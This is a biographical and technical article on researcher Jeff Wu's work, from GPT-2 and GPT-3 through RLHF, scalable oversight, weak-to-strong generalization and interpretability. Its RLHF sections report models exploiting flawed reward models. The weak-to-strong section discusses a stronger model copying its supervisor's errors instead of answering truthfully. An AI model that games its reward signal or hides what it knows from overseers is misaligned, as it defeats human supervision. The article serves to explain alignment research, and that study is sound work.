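# Jeff Wu: from GPT-2 at OpenAI to alignment and interpretability research at Anthropic

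## What did Jeff Wu do before OpenAI, and what was his part in GPT-2 and GPT-3?

Jeff Wu, who also publishes as Jeffrey Wu, is a machine learning researcher who helped build some of the first large language models and then spent years working on how to supervise and understand them. He joined the AI company OpenAI in August 2018, trained its language model GPT-2, and later moved to a rival company, Anthropic.

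A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). If a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the step, the model can write whole paragraphs. In symbols, the probability of a text $x$ made of tokens $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given all the tokens before it:

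$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Training changes them gradually so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower task or a chosen behaviour. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Next-token prediction does not solve it. A model that has only learned to continue web pages may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because web pages contain both.

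### Before OpenAI

According to a résumé from his OpenAI years, Wu earned bachelor's degrees in mathematics and computer science at MIT in 2012 and a master's at the start of 2013, for which he worked on a probabilistic programming language. A program in such a language describes a random process that might have produced some data, and the language then infers the likely causes from the observed data. For example, someone might write a few lines modelling whether a patient is ill and whether a test is positive, enter a positive result, and get the probability of illness. Statistical inference is built into these languages, so the programmer does not have to write it for each problem (American Scientist, 2015).

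Researchers who worked with standard statistical models usually wrote special-purpose code for each one because it ran faster than general-purpose code. In his master's thesis under the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, *Reduced traces and JITing in Church*, Wu (2013) argued that a very general programming language could still be fast, and reported progress towards one. He also explored a new algorithm for Gibbs sampling, a method that redraws one unknown quantity at a time, given the current values of the others, until the draws settle into the right distribution.

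From January 2013 to October 2016, Wu was founding engineer at Terminal.com, a start-up that provided cloud computing environments for scientific work and online courses. He helped design many of its core systems and managed a small team as the company grew from two people to twelve. One of its clients, the online-course company Udacity, bought the business in 2017, according to Class Central's *Udacity acquires CloudLabs, maker of Terminal.com*. By then Wu had moved to Google Research, where he built infrastructure for personalization. The models there represented users, web pages and YouTube videos as long lists of numbers learned from people's histories across Google's products. He also experimented with replacing simpler models that ignore the order of a sequence with recurrent neural networks, which process it in order. None of the jobs he lists before August 2018 involved training large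 language models.

(Several researchers share his name. dblp, a bibliography of computer science, keeps the OpenAI researcher apart from namesakes at Texas Instruments and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, among others.)

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, six months after Wu arrived. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) described the model in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They criticized how researchers then built language systems, which was to collect thousands of labelled examples of one task and train a system that could do that task and little else. Web text, however, is full of accidental demonstrations of tasks, such as a news story that quotes a politician in French and then translates the quotation. They guessed that a model with enough capacity might learn these tasks simply because doing so helps it predict the text.

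To get good training text, the team collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least three "karma", a rough count of other users' approval. The dataset, WebText, had slightly over 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. The team left out Wikipedia because many standard tests draw on it. They then trained four models, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and named the largest GPT-2.

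They tested the models "zero-shot", with no training on the specific task. At predicting text, GPT-2 beat the previous best result on seven of eight datasets. On LAMBADA, one of these, the model must predict the last word of a passage, which people can guess only from a long stretch of context. GPT-2 got 63% right, compared with a previous record of 59% and a human score above 95%.

On other tasks the results were much weaker:

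- **Reading comprehension.** GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on a test of questions about a document, where people score 89. It matched or beat three of four comparison systems, which had learned from more than 127,000 example questions that GPT-2 never used.
- **Summaries.** The researchers got these by adding "TL;DR:" to the end of a news article. On the standard automatic measure, the summaries barely outscored three sentences picked at random from the article.
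- **Translation from French.** GPT-2 scored 11.5 on the usual scale, when the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. That it could translate at all surprised the team, who had filtered out non-English pages and later found only about 10 megabytes of French in the data.
- **Factual questions.** It answered 4.1% correctly.

Radford and colleagues called this zero-shot performance "still far from use-able". The paper mattered because scores rose with model size on task after task, and even the largest model had not finished learning from its training text, so bigger models would probably do better. The team also checked whether test material had appeared in GPT-2's training text, and found that the overlap gave it a small but consistent advantage, too small to explain the results.

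The GPT-2 paper lists Alec Radford and Wu as equal contributors, ahead of four other authors. Wu is also second of seven names on OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). He writes in his résumé that he "trained GPT-2" and the early iterations of GPT-3, and that this took OpenAI's largest models from 110 million parameters to over 6 billion. The GPT-2 author list fits well with his claim to have trained that model.

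### The staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI released only the smallest version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abuse. It released the second size in May and the third in August. OpenAI later gave the sizes of these three as 124, 355 and 774 million parameters, slightly above the figures in the paper. The full model came out on 5 November, the same day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

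*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the nine-month delay was meant to give researchers time to study the smaller models before the larger ones were out, and the public time to get used to machine-written text. Wu is sixth of the report's fifteen authors, who are listed in descending order of contribution. So he had a real share in the report, but OpenAI's policy researchers led it.

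Some of what OpenAI learned in those months was worrying. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for several extremist ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company judged too low to rely on alone. Other findings favoured release. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and the full model got 6.91 while the next size down got 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. OpenAI had also found no strong evidence of misuse.

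That last finding is limited because Solaiman and colleagues had mostly watched public forums, where they acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals would be hard to see. Secrecy was also becoming less useful, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the report, returned to the decision in a 2024 essay that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. Clark thought that forecasts of this kind tend to come true eventually, but that he and others had been bad at predicting when, at what scale and how severely. He saw that as a serious problem for anyone who uses such forecasts to justify present policy.

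The cost of training such a model has since collapsed. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published a comparison, which Willison also quotes. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's AI chips for 168 hours, at about 8 dollars per chip per hour:

$$32 \times 168 \times 8 \approx 43{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

Karpathy could now beat GPT-2's score on a combined set of 22 tests with about three hours on a single eight-chip machine, for about 73 dollars. The cost has fallen 600-fold in seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Both the old and new costs cover only chip rental for one successful run, not salaries or failed attempts.

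### Scaling laws and GPT-3

The GPT-2 paper had shown that larger models did better. A year later Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how much better. They trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, and tracked the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss fell along smooth curves as they increased the number of parameters, the amount of data or the computing power, provided that neither of the other two was holding the model back. The exact shape of the network, such as how many layers it had, mattered very little. For the number of parameters $N$ the curve is a power law:

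$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $N_c$ is a constant fitted to the data. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, which is a 5% improvement. Ten times the parameters cuts the loss by about 16%. To halve it would take roughly 9,000 times as many, if the curve held that far.

Those returns are poor but predictable, and a laboratory that can predict the gain from a bigger model has a reason to pay for it. But Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to flatten somewhere, since the loss cannot reach zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of the theory of deep learning, describes such laws as local fits to experiments, whose slopes can differ from one setting to another.

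The contributions note in the scaling laws paper credits Wu, Benjamin Chess and Radford with developing the text datasets, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with leading the research. The main dataset, WebText2, extended GPT-2's collection with ten more months of Reddit links, to 20.3 million documents. The published constants depend on the text Wu helped assemble, but this evidence doesn't support calling him a discoverer of the scaling laws.

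GPT-3 was a bet that language models would keep improving as they got larger. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained a model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, by much the same method. Instead of fine-tuning it for each task, they put a description of the task in the text it was given, often with ten to a hundred worked examples. On the reading test where GPT-2 had scored 55, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85 with several. On a set of trivia questions, its accuracy rose from 64% with no examples to 71% with many. The 71% score beat fine-tuned systems that also answered without looking anything up. GPT-3 still did little better than chance at some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

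Wu is eighteenth of 31 authors on the GPT-3 paper, which lists him among seven people who "implemented the large-scale models, training infrastructure, and model-parallel strategies", the last being ways to split a model too big for one chip across many. Tom Brown, Dario Amodei, Ben Mann and Nick Ryder ran the pre-training experiments. This agrees with Wu's résumé, where he claims only the early iterations, up to a little over 6 billion parameters. One of the eight models in the paper has 6.7 billion, though Wu does not identify it as his. He helped build the infrastructure used for the 175-billion-parameter model that made GPT-3 famous, but other people led its training.

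Brown and colleagues also expected that scaling up next-word prediction alone would run into limits. The training objective weights every token equally, regardless of how much it matters to the reader. One remedy they proposed was to learn the objective from people, and they cited a 2019 paper on human preferences whose third author was Wu.

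## How did he move from training language models to learning from human feedback?

Wu worked on both training language models and learning from human feedback in 2019 and 2020. While OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, he, Paul Christiano and six colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter version on people's judgments of its writing (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). In 2020 Wu co-wrote the scaling laws and GPT-3 papers, a paper on pretraining with images, and a second paper on human feedback. All four papers that dblp lists for him in 2021 and 2022 are about human feedback or human evaluation of AI.

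In his résumé, Wu doesn't say why he made the change, but he describes himself as "interested in keeping the world safe" as machine learning and other technologies become more powerful.

### How RLHF works

People can usually say which of two summaries they prefer, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these preferences into a training signal.

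1. The language model writes two or more outputs for the same input, and a person picks the best.
2. Researchers train a reward model on these choices. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that produces a single number, the score.
3. The language model writes new outputs and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, in these projects one called PPO, then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A penalty stops it drifting too far from where it started.

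Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues give the loss for comparisons between two outputs in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). If $y_w$ is the output the person chose for input $x$, $y_l$ is the one they rejected and $r$ is the reward model's score, then

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen summary at 1.5 and the rejected one at 0.5. The difference is 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the reward model assigns a 73% probability to the person's choice, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Training lowers the loss by raising the scores of outputs that people choose relative to those they reject.

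The language model then trains on that score minus the penalty:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from $\pi_0$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model in training is 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a summary that scores 1.5, the penalty is 0.3 and the reward falls to 1.2. If it is a million times as likely, the penalty is 1.38 and the reward falls to 0.12. The reward model was trained only on text like the starting model's, so its scores for very different text may be unreliable.

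In 2019, GPT-2 learned from 5,000 comparisons to continue stories in a happier or more vivid style, and people preferred the new continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time. Summaries went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models became what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", skipping a text's opening pleasantries and then copying whole sentences from it. Raters still chose their summaries over human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles.

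The copying worried the researchers. They had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and a rater in a hurry can check a copied sentence quickly. So the raters rewarded copying and the models learned to do it, which the researchers didn't want.

They also made a coding error that flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Flipping the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but with both flipped, the text stayed fluent while training pushed the model toward the lowest possible human ratings. Raters had been told to mark down sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished.

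### Beating human-written summaries

The 2020 paper was a second attempt at summarization. Christiano led the team, and the four main researchers (Long Ouyang, Wu, Ziegler and Stiennon) randomized the order of their names. This time the team collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, trained the raters closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

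The data came from Reddit, where people often end a long post with their own short summary. Stiennon and colleagues kept about 123,000 posts, gathered almost 65,000 comparisons, and trained language models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. The figure for the 6.7-billion-parameter model was about 65%, even after the researchers corrected for its longer summaries.

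"Better than human" needs a qualification, because the human summaries were written by Reddit users condensing their own posts into a line or two. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues later acknowledged in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) that these summaries are often not good. The method also took a lot of labor and computing. Raters spent thousands of hours making the comparisons, and the reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running a single AI chip for 320 days.

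The most lasting lesson may be that a reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgment, and a language model trained against it for long enough will learn to exploit its errors. Using an earlier version of the reward model, the team trained a series of language models with weaker and weaker penalties for drift. At first people liked the summaries more. Then human ratings fell while the predicted ratings stayed high, and eventually the summaries with the best predicted ratings were the ones people liked least. One over-optimized summary, of a Reddit post complaining that a landlord had not fixed a broken fridge, begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and continues in that style, though it still conveys the gist.

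### Summarizing whole books

A more basic limit of RLHF is that someone has to be able to tell which output is better. A rater can read a Reddit post in a minute, but raters needed over 12 hours on average to read a novel and another hour to write a summary. In 2021 Wu and his colleagues chose novels as a test case for scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI on tasks too long or too hard for them to judge unaided. Wu is first author of the resulting paper and contributed equally with Ouyang. Ziegler, Stiennon and Ryan Lowe worked on it full-time for most of the project, and Christiano and Jan Leike managed the team.

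Their approach followed earlier proposals by Christiano and Leike to break a hard task into pieces that people can judge. A fixed algorithm cuts the book into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarizes each one. The algorithm joins those summaries together, the model summarizes the result, and so on until one summary is left. A typical book looked like this:

| Level | What the model reads | Number per book | Longest summary allowed |
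|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 600 tokens of the book itself | About 200 | 128 tokens |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 0 | About 20 | 192 tokens |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from level 1 | A few | 384 tokens |
| 3 | The summaries from level 2 | 1 | 384 tokens |

A passage from chapter 20 makes little sense alone, so the model also receives as many earlier summaries from the same level as fit within the 2,048 tokens it can take in at once.

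One model writes the summaries at every level, because each step is the same task of reading some text and shortening it. Raters first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the team trained a reward model and ran reinforcement learning as before. Above level 0, the text to summarize was a set of machine-written summaries. Raters judged the new summary only against that text, without reading the book, so one such task took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarize a book.

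The order of training mattered because a model can't learn much from summarizing bad summaries. Wu and colleagues first trained the model to summarize the opening passages of each book. Once those summaries looked reasonable, they moved on to the level 1 summary, which combined them, and only then trained on the whole tree. They rewarded each summary separately, so a good final summary did not raise the reward for the passage summaries beneath it.

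To the team's surprise, the last stage of training didn't help. Models trained only on the openings of books summarized whole books about as well as models trained at every level, and the final 175-billion-parameter model was noticeably worse than the one before it. The team suggested several explanations, including poor input summaries at the higher levels, but could not rule out a bug.

They had more success testing whether comparisons are a better use of raters' time than written examples, a question left over from 2020. For passages, a model trained on 10,000 examples plus 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 examples. Raters could also produce comparisons more than three times as fast as written examples.

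For the final test, the team took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, all too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Of the summaries by the best model, over 5% scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, which are marks that human summaries sometimes got too. On average the model was still far below the human writers. (The abstract speaks of matching human quality in about 5% of books, but the figure counts summaries, and each model wrote several per book.)

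Some of the errors came from splitting the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Mystery novels are hard for a similar reason, since a detail that looks trivial in chapter 2 may later be the key to solving the crime. The final summary can also miss a slow build-up of love or resentment if no single moment is important enough to include in the first round of summaries.

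The whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than the summaries at any single level, because errors at each level carried over into the next. Raters complained most about confusion between characters. Many summaries read as lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

The project showed that people can train a model on a task they never perform or check in full. It is weaker evidence that they can trust the result. A rater who sees only the lower-level summaries cannot tell if one of them is false, and the team paid people to read 40 books to find out how good the final summaries were. The tree of summaries helps with checking afterward, because a reader who doubts a claim can trace it to the original passage.

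### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the same method from summarization to almost anything a customer might ask of GPT-3. Leike and Lowe led the team, and Christiano was again among the main authors. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts and ranked the models' answers to 33,000 prompts. They ranked four to nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers gave 36 comparisons, and the contractor had to read the prompt only once.

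People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. At equal size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was no less biased on two standard tests, and a question with a false premise could still mislead it. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the model mostly reflected the wishes of the contractors and the researchers who instructed them, not those of humanity in general.

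Wu writes in his résumé that he "trained initial beta version of the instruct series". Ouyang and colleagues don't name who trained the earliest models. They report that GPT-3's customers rarely typed instructions because GPT-3 was bad at following them, so the contractors had to write the first prompts. Once OpenAI put an early instruct model online, customers began to write instructions, which supplied most of the prompts for the later versions.

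RLHF was awkward to run because it required training two models and the reinforcement learning was often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler method that kept the human comparisons central to Wu's projects but trained the language model on them directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In the paper's experiments, this method did as well as or better than RLHF with PPO at summarization and at single replies in a dialogue.

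### Models that criticize summaries

Wu also writes in his résumé that he wants to train "assistive systems that make humans smarter or wiser". He pursued this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022), to which he, William Saunders and Catherine Yeh contributed equally. Ouyang and Leike were among the other authors. The team trained a model to point out flaws in an answer, so that a rater would only have to check whether each criticism was right. The book project had approached the same problem by cutting the task into pieces.

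The task was to answer a question about a short text, such as "Summarize the story's setting." Raters listed every flaw they could find in a summary, some without help and some while seeing up to eight criticisms written by the model. Those with help found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for raters without help.

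To test whether raters were just accepting whatever the model suggested, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Raters with the model's help found the planted flaw 45% of the time, and those without it found the flaw 27% of the time. The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged the raters' criticisms, and considered about the same share valid in both groups (71% and 73%). So the model did help raters find real flaws, but most of the additional flaws were minor, and the model's criticisms were still much less useful than those people wrote.

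Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can detect flaws that it fails to describe. They had the model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them using either the model's estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw or its written criticisms, with a person judging how serious each criticism was. If choosing by the estimates gives better answers than choosing by the criticisms, the model is detecting flaws that it does not describe.

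For summaries, the estimates picked better answers than the written criticisms did, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. On some artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, the written criticisms worked better. A fairly innocent explanation for the gap in summaries is that the model may have recognized the style of a rater whose summaries tended to be poor, and marked the answer down without finding a particular flaw.

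If the gap does reflect hidden knowledge, this kind of help is limited, because a rater can check a criticism only if the model writes it. Saunders and colleagues conceded that their approach does not address problems a model cannot put into words, and that these may be a core difficulty of alignment.

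## What did he contribute to OpenAI's Superalignment team?

Wu co-wrote the Superalignment team's paper on training strong models with weak supervisors, and managed the core researchers on the team's project to find concepts inside GPT-4. Both projects bear on the problem, left open by self-critiquing, of what to do about information a model has but doesn't express in its output.

### The team and its aims

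OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They thought superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade, and that RLHF would not be enough to align it.

The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning such systems within four years. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be spent over the four years. The team lasted only until May 2024.

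Leike and Sutskever wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use vast amounts of computing power to have it work on more capable systems, rather than try to align a superintelligence directly. They would first need a way to train this AI on tasks that people cannot judge. They would also need to check the AI, partly by searching its internals for problems, and to test the whole process on models they had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

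The announcement names only Leike, Sutskever and the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, but OpenAI moved people from its existing alignment team into the new one. Wu lists his title as research engineer on his résumé and does not mention Superalignment, so the best evidence of his role is the papers' credits.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Suppose an AI writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code is safe to run, so their feedback would contain mistakes. Would a model trained on that feedback learn the mistakes too, or work out what people were trying to teach it?

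Nobody could test this directly in 2023 because superhuman AI didn't exist yet. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) tested an analogy, with a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman AI. Wu is listed last of twelve authors and is one of ten marked as primary authors. The paper doesn't specify what each author contributed.

For each task, the team trained three models:

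1. **The weak supervisor.** They fine-tuned a small model on half of the examples, using the correct answers. It then labelled the other half, with some mistakes.
2. **The student.** They fine-tuned a large model on the small model's labels.
3. **The ceiling.** They fine-tuned the same large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with good supervision.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures where the student lands between the other two:

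$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, then PGR is $(72 - 60)/(80 - 60) = 0.6$, or 60%. PGR is 0 when the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 when it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

A student might never score above 0, since its training rewards it for agreeing with the supervisor, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better because a large model has already learned a lot from its original training. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably has some idea of whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels only need to draw out a skill it already has.

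#### What they found

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case, but the margin depended heavily on the task.

For the language tasks, the team turned 22 standard datasets, on subjects such as common sense, ethics and the sentiment of a text, into yes-or-no questions. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Larger students recovered more than smaller ones, which is encouraging for supervising increasingly capable AI.

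In the chess task, the model had to find the best move in a puzzle. Students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was not much smaller, but almost none of it with the smallest supervisors. Larger students recovered less. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without any fine-tuning.

On the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%.

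The reward modelling result matters most for how companies aligned their models in practice, because RLHF depends on a reward model. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

#### Letting the student disagree

They then looked for ways to improve the students. The most successful was an added "confidence loss", which lets the student partly trust its own judgment. In ordinary training the student's target is the supervisor's label. With the confidence loss, the target is a mixture:

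$$\text{target} = (1 - \alpha)\, p_{\text{weak}} + \alpha\, \hat{p}_{\text{student}}$$

Here $p_{\text{weak}}$ is the supervisor's probability of "yes", $\hat{p}_{\text{student}}$ is the student's answer rounded to 1 for yes or 0 for no, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the student's answer. For the largest students, $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 40% and the student gives it 70%, which rounds to yes. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 40%. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target is $0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.85$, so the student becomes more confident in "yes" even though the supervisor gives "no" the higher probability.

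On the language tasks, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, as the team had hoped. But the method slightly lowered small students' performance. It also rounded answers using a cutoff that made half of each batch "yes", which is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

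In chess, it helped to have the small model supervise a slightly larger one, which then supervised a still larger one, and so on. This barely helped on language tasks and did nothing for reward modelling. For reward modelling, the team gained an extra 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without showing it which answers people preferred. None of the methods worked on every task, and Burns and colleagues presented them as proofs of concept, not as methods to deploy.

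The team also repeatedly checked its methods against the correct answers while developing them, which nobody could do for a task beyond human judgment. To avoid fooling themselves, they held back the full GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until the end.

#### Why the analogy may fail

Burns and colleagues gave two main reasons why their results might be too optimistic.

The first is that a superhuman AI may be very good at predicting what people will say, because it has read so much of what they write. If so, it could learn to give the answer its supervisor would give instead of the true one. The students in the experiments were surprisingly bad at copying their supervisors, and larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

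To see what would happen if copying were easy, the team added a sentence to each question giving the supervisor's answer. Average PGR fell from around 20% to almost zero, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss. This is probably the most worrying result in the paper, since it suggests that the good results depended on the students being bad at copying their supervisors.

The kind of mistake matters too. In another experiment, the team made several sets of labels with the same number of errors. The student often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, because there was no pattern to learn, but it quickly picked up the pattern when the errors fell on the longest questions. Human errors surely have patterns, though nobody knows how easily a superhuman AI would learn them.

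The other reason is that the large models had probably seen people do many of these tasks well, for example by answering science questions on a forum. A superhuman AI would have no examples of superhuman work to learn from, so its knowledge might be harder to draw out. The team had some evidence that weak supervision can still help without such examples. When they used AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, to supervise models that had learned from images without labels, those models still recovered about half of the gap.

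Later theoretical work partly supports this account. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors and traces the main limits to the quality of the weak supervisor and the training objective. It recommends starting with an accurate supervisor whose confidence is well calibrated, and not training the student on the supervisor's labels for too long.

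Burns and colleagues had seen the same danger in their experiments. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, it often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's mistakes, sometimes before finishing one pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

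The 2025 paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a student can outperform its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. This fits the experiments, where the confidence loss helped by making students disagree more with their teachers. The proof doesn't help when a student has learned to agree with its teacher.

### Explaining neurons

Weak-to-strong training tries to get a model to report what it knows, while interpretability researchers try to find this out by looking inside the model. Wu was already working on interpretability in May 2023, two months before OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, when he and nine colleagues published *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). He and William Saunders led and managed the project, and he and Leike managed team members who worked on it.

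A neuron is a small unit of a neural network that produces a number, its activation, for each token the model reads. Researchers used to work out what a neuron responds to by looking through examples by hand, which is hopeless for a model with billions of parameters. The project gave the job to GPT-4, in three steps that The Decoder also described at the time:

1. GPT-4 sees passages of text along with the neuron's activations, and writes a short explanation of what makes the neuron active.
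2. GPT-4 then sees only the explanation and some text, and simulates the neuron by guessing its activation on each token.
3. The explanation gets a score for how well the guesses match the real activations. A perfect match scores 1.

The team did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, the model Wu had trained four years earlier. Just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly, that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than explanations written by people.

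Even a high score can mislead. One neuron was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation that it responds to "stop" in general still scored well. The explanations also cover only what activates a neuron, not what it does. A neuron that responds to full stops might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences.

Wu experimented with changing the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its activation. Some of the changes made neurons easier to explain. He also built the tools for ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see the effect.

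### Sparse autoencoders

The scores may be low partly because neurons are the wrong thing to explain, since a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find better units. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network trained to represent the model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large learned set, and to reconstruct the original activations from those features. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

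*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes training a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. The paper came out in June, after Leike and Sutskever had left OpenAI. Wu, again the last author, managed the core researchers and worked on the quality metrics and the website for browsing the features.

#### The top-k rule

If $x$ is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

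$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. If $k$ were 2 and four features scored 3.1, 0.2, 1.7 and 0.4, TopK would keep only 3.1 and 1.7. The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ then rebuilds the activations from the kept scores, and $b$ is a learned offset. Training makes the rebuilt activations $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$.

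Earlier sparse autoencoders limited the number of active features by penalizing their total strength. Researchers had to tune the penalty by trial and error, and it shrank useful features along with useless ones. Gabriel Goh suggested the top-k rule, which dates from 2013 and lets researchers choose how many features are active.

Large autoencoders also tend to waste most of their capacity on "dead" features that never become active. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in the team's tests. The team cut this to 7% in its largest autoencoder, trained on 40 billion tokens, by changing how training started and using dead features to help correct the remaining errors.

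#### How good were the features?

An autoencoder can rebuild activations well and still find nothing a person would recognize, so Gao and colleagues used several other tests:

- **Does the model still work?** They replaced activations at one layer of GPT-4 with the rebuilt ones. It then predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.
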